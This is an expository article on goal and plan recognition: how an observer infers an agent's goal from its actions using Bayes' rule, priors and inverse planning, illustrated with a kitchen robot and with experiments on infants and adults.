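# Inferring what another agent wants from its actions and words

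## The problem and the basic calculation

Goal inference is working out what an agent wants from what it does and says. Both the agent and the observer may be a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. A goal is a state of affairs, or an ordering of outcomes, that the agent's choices tend to bring about. People infer goals constantly, mostly without noticing. For example, a driver slows down after seeing someone on the kerb glance over a shoulder, who may be about to cross. Engineers would like machines to infer goals too, since a machine needs some idea of what people are trying to do in order to help them or keep out of their way. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call the task goal recognition, or plan recognition when they also want to infer the steps the agent plans to take. Psychologists study it as part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires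 and intentions to others and to predict behaviour from them.

A simple example illustrates most of the difficulties. A helper robot in Ana's kitchen has a list of three things she might be doing: making tea, pasta or soup. Ana fills a large pot with water and puts it on the stove. She is about to sterilise jam jars, which is not on the list.

### What an observer has to assume

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next one, or she may be taking an erratic route to the place she was heading for all along. Her movements alone don't show which explanation is right. Baker and colleagues call the problem ill-posed, meaning that the data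 do not fix a single answer, and compare it to vision, in which we infer a three-dimensional scene from a flat image that many scenes could have produced.

To infer a goal from behaviour, the observer also needs three other things. The first is a list of candidate goals. The second is a prior, which is how probable it considers each candidate before it sees the behaviour. Boiling a large pot of water suits cooking pasta and preparing for a home birth about equally well, and only the prior makes pasta the better guess. The third is an assumption about how goals lead to actions. If Ana were equally likely to boil a pot whatever her goal, the pot would be no evidence of what she wants. If she usually did the opposite of what would serve her goal, the pot would be evidence against pasta.

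Methods for inferring goals usually assume that agents are roughly rational, meaning that they tend to choose actions that get them what they want without too much waste. *What's the Context?*, a 2021 survey of goal recognition by Masters and Vered, lists twenty assumptions that researchers frequently make, often without stating them. Most methods assume that the agent has a single goal and does not change it halfway. Most also assume that the observer and agent share the same picture of the world and of how much time or effort actions take, so the observer can ask what it would want if it were acting that way itself. This shortcut is less useful for a robot that lacks the agent's basic knowledge of the world.

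### Where the idea came from

In AI the subject dates from the late 1970s. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978) described understanding someone's actions as inferring their goal and organising the actions into a plan, in *The plan recognition problem*. They built a system called BELIEVER, which they offered as a psychological theory of how human observers do this. Question-answering systems provided a more practical motive. Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982) pointed out in *Beyond question answering* that users of these systems expect a response to goals they have not stated, so the system has to recognise the user's plan before it can plan a helpful reply.

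Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, then expressed the problem in logic. His recogniser uses a library of plans and their steps. Suppose the library contains hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque, and the observer learns that someone has fetched a gun. The library records that hunters and robbers fetch guns, but this does not imply that anyone who fetches a gun is a hunter or a robber. To draw that conclusion, Kautz has to assume that the library is complete, so that every step anyone takes belongs to some plan in it. If the person then goes to a bank, they could be robbing it or cashing a cheque on the way to go hunting. To conclude that it is a robbery, Kautz also has to assume that the steps belong to a single plan unless there is reason to think otherwise.

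One of Kautz's worked examples comes from cooking and closely resembles Ana's case. In his miniature cookbook, only pasta dishes involve boiling, so an observer who sees a cook boil water concludes with certainty that the cook is making pasta. Kautz acknowledged that the method suits stereotypical behaviour, where a designer can list in advance every way of achieving a goal, and that anyone who enlarges the library has to revise the assumptions.

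Philosophers had meanwhile been asking what it means to attribute a goal to something. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one predicts its behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict that an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act to further those desires, given those beliefs. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this third strategy predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires. He acknowledged that few philosophers had accepted this view, but one can use the strategy without sharing it.

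Dennett's rule for desires is to attribute the ones the agent ought to have. The first candidates are basics such as food, comfort and the absence of pain, and an observer should have a special explanation before attributing a strange or self-destructive desire. The rule in effect provides a list of candidate desires and a prior over them. For example, an observer who sees a woman at a stove would guess that she wants to make dinner. The rule is sensible, though it favours ordinary desires. Dennett also noticed that actions reveal little about the details of a desire. He imagines someone who wants a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, and asks how anyone could attribute so specific a desire to a person who had not put it into words.

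The third origin is the study of infants. Developmental psychologists measure how long a baby looks at a scene, assuming that babies look longer at what they did not expect. In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys. Infants as young as six months looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the same toy. They had apparently connected the reach with the toy rather than the location. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, thinks that this falls short of goal attribution, since a baby could link a hand with a toy without understanding that the hand moved in order to get it.

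Csibra, György Gergely and others ran experiments to address that gap. Infants watched an animated ball jump over an obstacle to reach a second ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed the ball making the same jump in one ending and going straight across in the other. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. In a control version, the obstacle had stood behind the ball from the start, so the original jump served no purpose, and the preference disappeared. The infants seem to have attributed a goal to the ball only when it had moved efficiently, and then to have expected it to keep doing so. Csibra and Gergely call this the teleological stance. It relates an action to an end state and to the physical surroundings, and unlike Dennett's intentional stance it involves no beliefs or desires.

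Later work varied how much effort the agent made. *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants* (Liu, 2020) reports that six-month-olds look longer when an agent jumps higher than a barrier requires. Ten-month-olds watched a character that would jump a low barrier but not a medium one to reach one companion, and a medium barrier but not a high one to reach another. When both companions then stood in the open, the infants expected the character to choose the one it had worked harder to reach. If that reading is right, babies who cannot yet talk infer how much someone values a goal from how much effort they will make to reach it.

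### Agents that know about the observer

The ball in these animations behaves as if nobody were watching. People often know they are being watched, and the same action can then be quite different evidence about what they want. Researchers distinguish three situations, and the names of the first two go back to Cohen, Perrault and Allen.

In keyhole recognition, the agent does not know about the observer or ignores it, as if the observer were peering through a keyhole. In intended recognition, the agent knows about the observer and acts so as to be understood. In the third situation, the agent wants to hide its goal from the observer. Masters and Vered call this deceptive recognition, while *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) calls it obstructed recognition.

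An agent that wants to be understood chooses, among the ways of reaching its goal, one that distinguishes that goal from the alternatives. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) formalizes this for robots. It defines a plan as more legible the closer an observer who watches it would come to assigning all probability to the true goal. To find such a plan, the robot needs a second-order theory of mind, meaning a model of what the observer thinks the robot wants. In the paper's tests, more legible plans were generally less efficient, and the possible gain in legibility varied by task. Ana could make her goal more legible by lining up the jars on the counter before touching the pot, which would take her a minute longer but save the robot a lot of computation. If the robot knows she is trying to be understood, it can also learn from what she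 leaves out, because if she were making pasta, she would probably have put the packet where the robot could see it.

*Explicability?* (2018), a survey of interpretable behaviour in agents, points out that hiding a goal is the reverse of the same problem, in which the agent uses its model of the observer to keep several goals plausible. If the jam were a surprise present, Ana might leave the jars in the cupboard and put out some spaghetti. This will fool an observer that always assumes it is watching unnoticed, which researchers in deceptive planning call a naive observer. An observer that suspects a trick also faces difficulties. Masters and Vered note that a deceiver may be acting rationally given its own costs, yet look suboptimal or even irrational to an observer who judges it by different ones.

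Most of the technical work nevertheless makes the keyhole assumption, that the observed agent takes no account of its observer. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, found that the vast majority of plan-recognition methods do so, and *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) still leaves agents that know about their observer to future research. It gives a drone watching the ground from high altitude as an example of a setting where the assumption holds. A robot in a kitchen is easier to notice, but for the calculation that follows, suppose that Ana has got used to it and ignores it.

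### Bayes' rule

Kautz's logic lets the observer either keep a goal or strike it out, and that is too brittle for real behaviour. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, give the example of a cook who intends to make soup, picks up an onion, chops it, and then picks up a plate before going on. If no recipe for soup in the library includes a plate, a strict recogniser rejects soup altogether, however well the rest fits. With probabilities the observer can count the plate as odd and keep soup in play. The rule for doing so is Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability:

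P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the prior. P(action | goal) is the likelihood: how probable the action would be if that goal were the true one. P(goal | action) is the posterior, the probability of the goal once the observer has counted the evidence. In words, a goal gains credit to the extent that it was plausible beforehand and would have made the action likely. To turn the products into probabilities, the observer divides each by the sum of all of them:

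P(g | a) = P(a | g) P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) P(g′)

where g is the goal in question, a is the action, and the sum runs over every goal g′ on the candidate list.

Suppose the robot starts with probabilities of 0.5 for tea, 0.3 for pasta and 0.2 for soup, because Ana drinks a lot of tea. It also needs likelihoods, which it gets from a model of how a person with each goal would act. People seldom heat a large pot of water for tea, so tea gets 0.05. Pasta gets 0.6, and soup, which can also start with frying an onion, gets 0.45. The likelihoods need not add up to one, because each assumes a different goal.

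| Candidate goal | Prior | Likelihood of the large pot | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| Pasta | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.61 |
| Soup | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.090 | 0.31 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.295 | 1.00 |

The pot of water has made tea the least probable goal, though it began as the most probable. Pasta began behind tea by 3 to 5, but the pot is twelve times as likely if Ana wants pasta as if she wants tea, so pasta ends up ahead by a little over 7 to 1. The pot favours pasta over soup by only 4 to 3, and the rest of pasta's lead over soup comes from the prior. If the robot had started with equal priors, which papers in this field often assume for simplicity, pasta would have come out at 0.55 and soup at 0.41. When Ana acts again, the robot can use the posteriors as its new priors and repeat the calculation.

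People's judgements show a similar balance. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe told sixteen adults that a mouse had learned to run more or less directly to a piece of cheese, and showed them four of its runs through a simple maze. In one condition, every run fitted that description. In the other, the mouse always went to a particular unmarked spot before going to the cheese. The first run was identical in both conditions, and after it both groups expected the mouse to take the direct route from a new starting point. Those who then saw the detours grew more confident with each run that the mouse would make a detour again. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, because the prior favours the simple goal until the accumulated evidence for the complicated one outweighs it. This was a small study of a cartoon mouse, but models of this kind also predicted people's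 judgements well in the three larger maze experiments in the 2009 paper.

It is unclear whether people do anything like this arithmetic in their heads. Clarke argues in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational* that people seem to identify some goals through fast processes that are closed to introspection and to most of what the person knows, and so are more like perception than like reasoning towards the best explanation. The two views are closer than they look, because Baker and colleagues also describe action understanding as unconscious and effortless, like seeing, and a perceptual system can have a prior built into it. The question does not arise for a robot, since its designers can program the rule.

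They cannot program a comparison with a goal that nobody thought of. The sum in Bayes' rule runs over the candidate list, so the posteriors always add up to one, whatever Ana is doing. Kautz had already noted that a Bayesian observer implicitly treats its hypotheses as exhaustive. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the standard definition, in which the task is to rank a set of candidates so that the true goal comes out as the most likely. The robot's table has no row for sterilising jars, so the 0.61 for pasta means only that pasta is more likely than tea or soup.

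## Listing candidate goals and using context and social setting to weigh them

Before an observer can use Bayes' rule to compare tea, pasta and soup as possible goals, someone has to list them and give each a prior. Sometimes the observer can list the goals just by looking at the scene. In most maze experiments, for example, each object the agent could walk to is a candidate. This doesn't work in a kitchen, where a pot and a tap serve dozens of purposes. A designer can instead write down what people usually do in kitchens, get the same kind of common-sense knowledge from a language model, or ask people.

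Zhuang and Lingnau (2021) studied how the mind sorts actions in *The characterization of actions at the superordinate, basic and subordinate level*, but their method can also produce candidate goals. They showed twenty German speakers everyday verbs and gave them thirty seconds per verb to write at least two more specific versions. For "cook", the most frequent answers were "cook noodles" and "cook soup", which make up most of the robot's list. The method collects whatever comes to mind first, so it will nearly always miss less obvious goals such as sterilising jam jars.

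### Choosing the grain

The designer also has to decide how specific the goals on the list should be. Zhuang and Lingnau's participants grouped cooking, eating and drinking under "taking in food", so someone at a stove could be described as taking in food, cooking, or cooking noodles. This work was modelled on Eleanor Rosch's research on objects, in which the same thing is a fruit, an apple and a Golden Delicious. Rosch found the middle level the most informative, since people could list more features common to all apples than to all fruit, and naming the variety added few further features.

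How finely a helper should divide the candidate goals depends on whether the distinctions would change what it does. Suppose the robot merges pasta and soup into "cooking". After Ana puts the large pot on the stove, cooking has a probability of 0.92 and tea has 0.08. That is enough to justify turning on the extractor fan, but the robot can't tell whether to fetch the colander or the stock cubes. Coarse goals also cover more possibilities that nobody thought to list. "Preparing food" would include making jam, although the robot still wouldn't know that Ana needs tongs for the jars.

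Dividing the list too finely causes a different problem. Suppose the designer replaces pasta with pasta for one, for two and for four, and gives each a third of pasta's prior of 0.3. The pot is equally likely under all three, so each ends up with a probability of 0.20. Soup, still a single entry, has 0.31 and now ranks first, even though the pasta entries total 0.61. A robot that acts on the top entry would fetch the stock cubes only because of how the designer divided the list. To avoid this, it can add up related entries and decide between pasta and soup before choosing a portion size. Similarly, when several plans explain the observations equally well, Kautz's logical recogniser concludes only what they have in common.

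Entries must also be mutually exclusive, or the observer will count the same probability twice. "Cooking" and "cooking pasta", for example, can't be alternatives on the same list. The *PAIR tutorial slides AAAI 2026* (2026) reproduce a 1986 cooking hierarchy in which Kautz and James Allen included such exclusions. Under one of their rules, no single action can be both making fettuccine Alfredo and making fettuccine marinara.

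Subgoals need separate treatment because they are parts of a larger goal and don't compete with it. *Neural coding of prior expectations in hierarchical intention inference* gives the example of quenching one's thirst, which involves grasping a glass, opening a tap, filling the glass and closing the tap. Ana wants to fill the pot, boil the water, sterilise the jars and make jam, all at once. The observer has to decide how far up this chain of goals to go, since the jam is presumably for something too. Kautz stops at End events, which are not part of any other event in the library, and concedes in a footnote that the idea may be problematic in general. Inferring "sterilise the jars" is enough for the robot to know what to fetch.

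### Where the prior comes from

The most obvious source is the base rate, meaning how often people pursue each goal. People pick up base rates just by watching. In *What Are They Up To?* (Chambon, Domenech and colleagues, 2011), thirty adults watched films of a hand about to lift, turn or move a block. The films stopped early, and participants said which action was under way. In the first session, all three actions were equally common. In the second, the researchers mixed in clearer films, in which one action occurred 55% of the time and the others 22% each. With the shortest films, participants then identified the common action 57% of the time and the others 38%, compared with 44% and 43% in the first session. The gap nearly closed with longer films, as expected from Bayes' rule, because the prior matters most when there is little other evidence.

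The place where an action happens can also help an observer infer its goal. Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues (2005), in *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, showed 23 people films of a hand picking up a cup from a table set out as if before tea or as if after it. The same two grips appeared equally often in both settings. All the participants thought the hand was picking up the cup to drink in the first setting and to clean up in the second. Kroczek, Roidl and colleagues (2026), in *How are woodworking and baking represented as we walk from the workshop*, cite earlier experiments in which an unsuitable background interfered with recognising an action, while a suitable one helped when the action was hard to make out.

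Time of day can change the inferred goal even if the place and the action stay the same. Suppose the robot has noticed that Ana nearly always makes tea in the morning, so its morning prior is 0.9 for tea and 0.05 each for pasta and soup. She puts the same large pot on the stove, and the likelihoods are still 0.05 for tea, 0.6 for pasta and 0.45 for soup.

| Candidate goal | Usual prior | Posterior after the pot | Morning prior | Posterior after the pot |
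|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| Pasta | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Soup | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The pot is still twelve times as likely if Ana wants pasta as if she wants tea. But tea started the morning 18 times as likely as pasta, so it is still 1.5 times as likely after the robot accounts for the pot. How finely the list divides the goals matters here too. Tea is the most likely single entry, but pasta and soup have a combined probability of 0.54, so the robot should think it slightly more likely that Ana is cooking than that she is making tea.

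An agent's role can narrow the list of candidate goals before the agent acts. Tauber and Steyvers (2011), in *Using Inverse Planning and Theory of Mind for Social Goal Inference*, used two roles with fixed goals. A cop wants to catch the robber, and a robber wants first to avoid the cop and then to get the loot. In the experiment, 28 students watched short animations of a triangle moving through a small building and judged whether it was the cop or the robber. When the triangle looked towards the other character and then moved towards it, most people answered "cop". When a closed door blocked the triangle's view, they were unsure, because it might not have known who was there. The paper opens with the example of a man who runs into a bank just before closing time, a minute after some robbers. He may be trying to stop them, or he may want to cash a cheque and not know they are inside.

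A person in a fixed role can still have goals that change from minute to minute. *Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment*, by Ong, Quieta and Basura, models a nurse in a simulated hospital who has to respond to emergencies as they arise. The observer keeps a probability for each possible intention and uses these probabilities to predict where the nurse will go next, which a robot sharing the corridor would need to know.

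Conventions also raise some priors and lower others. If Ana's household always has soup for Sunday lunch, a pot on the stove at noon on Sunday probably means soup. Chambon and colleagues found a similar expectation about fairness. In two of their experiments, participants watched a game in which a second player could either cooperate with the first or refuse. Participants recognised the second player's move faster when it repaid the first player in kind. This happened even in the opening session, when such moves were no more common than others, so participants apparently had the expectation before the experiment began.

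Finally, the observer can use what it knows about how the people present relate to each other. If Ana's brother usually helps her, he is probably coming into the kitchen to help. Even infants seem to reason this way. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) showed 14- and 15-month-olds a cartoon character struggling to push a boulder up a hill. A second character helped, and a third pushed the boulder back down. Later, when a wall blocked the first character's path, infants looked longer on average if the former hinderer moved the wall (20.9 seconds) than if the former helper did (17.2 seconds), which suggests that they expected the helper to help. When the character behind the wall was a stranger, the difference disappeared. Pepe and colleagues infer that infants had learned about a relationship, not about a generally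 kind character. However, in a third experiment, infants showed no expectation about whether the helper would choose its old partner or a newcomer.

Whether infants also prefer helpers is much less certain. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment in 37 laboratories. Among the infants who watched one character help a climber and another hinder it, 49.34% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found a preference, but it used a different scene and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. An infant could also recognise help without preferring the character who gives it.

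### Goals about other people's goals

If Ana's brother takes the pot off the stove, he may be helping her or getting in her way, and an observer can't tell which without some idea of what she wants. In *Theory-based Social Goal Inference*, Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum tested whether people recognise such social goals from simple patterns of movement, taking moving closer as approach and moving away as avoidance. Twenty people watched two dots in a maze and judged whether each was approaching or avoiding the other, while the walls changed and the movements stayed the same. When a dot moved towards the other although there was an exit behind it, people judged that it was approaching. Without the exit, the same movement left them unsure, because the dot might have been trying to escape past the other one. A model based only on the dots' movements relative to each other gave the same answer both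 times, but a model that calculated what a rational dot would do in that maze changed its answer as people did.

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended this model to helping and hindering. Its maze contains a flower, a tree and two characters, Small and Large. Small wants to reach either the flower or the tree. Large may also want to reach one of them, or may want to help or hinder Small.

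The model first rewards Small for being near its goal and subtracts a penalty for each move. The reward is max(ρ(1 − d/δ), 0), where d is the walking distance to the goal, ρ is the reward at the goal itself, and δ is the distance at which the reward reaches zero. A small δ suits a goal like a drinking fountain, which is useful only to someone standing next to it, while a large δ suits one like a flower, which can also be enjoyed from further away.

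If Large has a social goal, its own reward depends on Small's:

Large's reward = k × (Small's expected reward) − (cost of Large's action)

If k is positive, Large does better when Small does better, so Large helps; if k is negative, Large hinders. The size of k is how much Large cares about Small compared with its own effort. Because this definition doesn't depend on any particular movement, pushing Small towards the flower, clearing a boulder out of its path and stepping aside can all count as help, depending on the situation.

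Next, the model computes how each character would plan. Both are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. Small treats Large as something that moves at random, while Large predicts what Small will do, given Small's goal. The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer Large's goal from the movements. It starts with a flat prior, which gives each goal equal probability, and sums over both of Small's possible goals and a range of values for ρ, δ and k. It can therefore infer that Large is helping even when Small's goal isn't specified.

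Ullman and colleagues tested the model on twenty adults using 24 short animations, stopping each one at four points. At each stop, participants chose Large's goal from flower, tree, help and hinder. The rival model used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the characters and whether it was shrinking. The researchers fitted this rival model directly to the participants' answers, which gave it a considerable advantage. The table shows how closely each model's probabilities correlated with people's judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match.

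| Large's goal | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue model worked slightly better for object goals and much worse for social goals. It usually identified Large's goal as social, but often gave helping and hindering about equal probability when people were sure which it was. It also did poorly when the researchers fitted it to scenes without a movable boulder and tested it on scenes with one, where its correlation with people's judgements was only 0.42.

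The inverse-planning model had its own failures. In one scene, Large gives Small a push when Small is already almost at the flower. People took this as strong evidence of helping, but it wasn't strong evidence under the model, because Small would soon have arrived anyway and Large could have saved itself the effort. The model also can't explain why people help with causes they consider hopeless, since in the model help has value only if it has some chance of success.

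Cue models have since improved. *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition* (Malik and Isik, 2023) describes a neural network that represents each frame of an animation as a set of characters and objects, with links between those that touch. After training on people's judgements of whether an interaction was friendly, neutral or adversarial, the network predicted judgements of similar animations better than an inverse-planning model did. The inverse-planning model did better on 100 animations with new layouts and goals, but it needed thousands of times as much computing power.

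People may use both methods. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, scanned the brains of 25 people watching such animations. Each model explained part of the activity both in areas involved in social perception and in areas involved in thinking about minds. The researchers had expected the cue model to match the first set of areas and the planning model to match the second. An exploratory analysis found that the match with the cue model rose and then fell during each ten-second film, while the match with the planning model grew. This would make sense if people form a quick visual impression and then work out the goals behind it, although the scans were too slow to establish the order of events within a region.

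### When the prior is too strong

A prior that helps on average can cause errors in particular cases. In Chambon and colleagues' experiments, some actions were more common than others only in the clear films. In the films that stopped early, every action was equally common, so participants were relying on a pattern that no longer held. When they judged simple actions such as lifting a block, this did not significantly reduce their accuracy on the less expected ones, but it did when they had to infer a player's strategy from a sequence of moves. Even with the longest of these films, accuracy on the unexpected strategies fell from 86% to 80%. Priors seem to have more influence when a goal is further removed from the movement itself, and those are the goals a helper most needs to know.

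Misleading surroundings can have the same effect. In *Age-related differences in the weighting of kinematic and contextual information*, participants judged whether a hand was reaching for an object to eat it or to move it. An unsuitable context made them slower and less accurate, even when they had seen enough of the movement for it to be more reliable than the context. People also tend to see social goals where there are none. Malik and Isik's collection included 296 animations whose characters had no friendly or hostile goals, yet people rated 120 of these as adversarial and 80 as friendly. Some of those judgements are understandable, since two characters who each want to carry the same ball to the same place look as if they are cooperating.

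An observer stereotypes when it takes its prior from a group and gives too little weight to evidence about the individual. If the robot has learned from many households that children at a stove are usually playing, it will need more evidence to recognise that a child is making breakfast than it would for an adult making the same movements. The group's base rate may be accurate and still be a poor guide to a child who cooks every day. The error can also reinforce itself. If the robot records every ambiguous morning as a tea morning, tea mornings will make up more and more of its records, and the next large pot will do less to shift its estimate away from tea.

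A robot can be slow to recognise a rare goal even when the designer has listed it. Suppose sterilising jars is on the list with a prior of 0.001, and the large pot has a likelihood of 0.95 under that goal. After Ana puts the pot on the stove, the probability that she is sterilising jars is still only about 0.003, and making pasta is roughly 190 times as probable. Suppose also that each thing she does with the jars is ten times as likely if she is sterilising them as if she is making pasta. Sterilising becomes more probable than pasta only after three such actions. Until then, the robot will interpret her handling of the jars as tidying, and it may already have put the spaghetti in the water.

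One remedy is a flatter prior, which lets unusual goals overtake common ones on less evidence. This makes sense when the base rates come from other people or another setting, or when missing a rare goal would do serious harm. It also suits experiments like those of Ullman and colleagues, which study what people infer from the movements themselves. But a completely flat prior discards what is known about how common each goal is, and it isn't neutral, because the probabilities depend on how the designer divides up the goals. If the list has one entry each for tea, pasta and soup, pasta gets a third of the probability, but splitting pasta into three portion sizes raises its share to three fifths.

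A better approach is to flatten the prior more when it is based on less data. Suppose the robot's morning prior comes from only twenty mornings: eighteen with tea, one with pasta and one with soup. A common correction is to add one imaginary morning to each count. Tea then has a prior of 0.83 instead of 0.9, and after the large pot the posteriors are 0.31 for tea, 0.39 for pasta and 0.30 for soup, so pasta is now the most likely goal. With two hundred mornings in the same proportions, the correction makes almost no difference, and tea remains the most likely at 0.44.

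## From actions to goals

The robot's likelihoods, such as the 5% chance that Ana would use the large pot for tea, have so far been guesses. No designer could write down a number for every action under every goal, and the right numbers change whenever something in the kitchen moves. Inverse planning calculates the likelihoods instead. For each candidate goal, the observer plans as someone with that goal would and checks how well the observed action fits.

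### From costs to likelihoods

For each goal g and each available action a, the observer finds the best plan that starts with a and achieves g. It adds up the cost of that plan, C(a, g), in whatever the agent is trying to save, such as time or effort. It then converts the costs into probabilities:

P(a | g) = exp(−β C(a, g)) / Σ exp(−β C(a′, g))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum runs over every action a′ the agent could have taken at that moment. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the agent picks its best action. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses this formula, and most of the methods below use a close variant. Researchers call an agent that chooses this way Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the energies of particles has the same form.

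Suppose Ana can start with either the kettle or the large pot, and we measure effort in minutes. She could start with the kettle for any of the three goals, since a cook can also use it to heat water for pasta or to make stock for soup.

| Goal | Best plan starting with the kettle | Best plan starting with the pot | Extra cost of the pot | Likelihood of the pot at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.05 |
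| Pasta | 6.4 | 6 | −0.4 | 0.60 |
| Soup | 7 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

If Ana wants tea, starting with the pot costs 3 more than starting with the kettle. The pot therefore gets a weight of exp(−3), about 0.05, for every 1 that the kettle gets, so its probability is 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05. These costs reproduce the robot's original guesses. Soup takes longer than tea however Ana starts, but this doesn't make soup a less likely goal, because the formula only compares plans for the same goal.

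The next table shows what happens with other values of β, using the robot's usual prior.

| β | Likelihood of the pot if Ana wants tea | Posterior: tea | Posterior: pasta | Posterior: soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000005 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

At β = 0, Ana chooses at random, so her choice of the pot is no evidence of her goal and the posteriors equal the priors. At β = 0.2, tea is still the most likely goal. At β = 5, the robot puts the chance of tea at about one in two million after seeing a single action. That would be reckless, since people sometimes pick up the wrong thing.

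The meaning of β's size depends on the units of cost, because the formula uses only β multiplied by the cost. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), for example, sets β at 0.5 in a game where each step costs 3 points, which makes a wasted step as unlikely as a β of 1.5 would if each step cost 1. The paper fixed β in advance and used the same value in all four experiments. Other researchers choose the value that best fits people's judgements, which gives the model some advantage.

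The agent's alternatives matter as much as the action it took. If the kettle is broken and Ana knows it, she has to use the pot whatever she wants to make. The likelihood of the pot is then 1 under every goal, and the probability that she wants tea goes back to 0.5. An observer that plans can account for this by removing the kettle from the available actions, but one that had learned from experience how often tea-makers use large pots would get it wrong.

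### Testing the model on people

In 2009, Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in a similar way. In their first experiment, they showed sixteen people dots moving on a grid with a wall rising from the bottom edge. They said each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals, labelled A, B and C. In 99 short animations, the dot stopped partway and participants rated how likely each goal was. The model gave the alien a penalty of 1 for each straight step or pause, √2 for each diagonal step, and nothing once it had reached its goal.

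In some animations the wall had a gap. Goal B was in the bottom right corner, so an alien heading there would have saved steps by going through the gap. Participants evidently considered the route the alien hadn't taken, because they rated B less likely when it went over the top of a wall with a gap than when it made the same movements around a solid wall.

An alien might also take a roundabout route because it has changed its mind or has something to do on the way. The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning, each with different assumptions about goals, and a simple rule based only on the direction of the last move. The table shows how closely each correlated with people's average judgements in three experiments.

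| Assumption | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting the next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The last move shows the goal | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the second experiment, people watched a complete path and then said which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. A model with a fixed goal has to give the same answer for every point on the path, but people's answers changed. In the third experiment, 23 people watched an alien travel to a single visible goal, sometimes through the same unmarked spot from different starting points, and predicted its route from somewhere new. The subgoal model matched their predictions best. As with the mouse and the cheese, large or repeated detours outweighed the prior favouring a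 simple goal.

The last-move rule involves no planning, but it came very close in the first experiment, and it is good enough for an agent that walks straight to what it wants. It failed mainly on a few animations in which the latest moves fitted A and B equally well. Participants still rated A nearly twice as likely, because the alien had earlier gone around the wall instead of through the gap.

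In every experiment, the model that best matched people's answers also made the aliens' movements most probable. Baker and colleagues calculated that probability without using people's answers, so it gives separate support for the different model that did best in the third experiment. An observer could therefore use Bayes' rule to choose between kinds of goal as well as between goals. If Ana puts down the pot and reaches for the kettle, the robot can compare the possibility that she has changed her mind with the possibility that she was always going to make tea, but inefficiently.

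A model that lacks the right kind of goal can make behavior look more random than it is. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model worked best with a β of 0.5, while the changing-goal model worked best with 2. The fixed-goal model needed the lower value, which assumes more erratic aliens, because it could explain changes of direction only as random errors. A very low β can similarly be a sign that the true goal isn't on the list. The exact value mattered little, though. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), which used similar animations, the correlation for one version of the changing-goal model stayed between 0.92 and 0.98 as β went from 0.25 to 4.

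### Inferring beliefs together with desires

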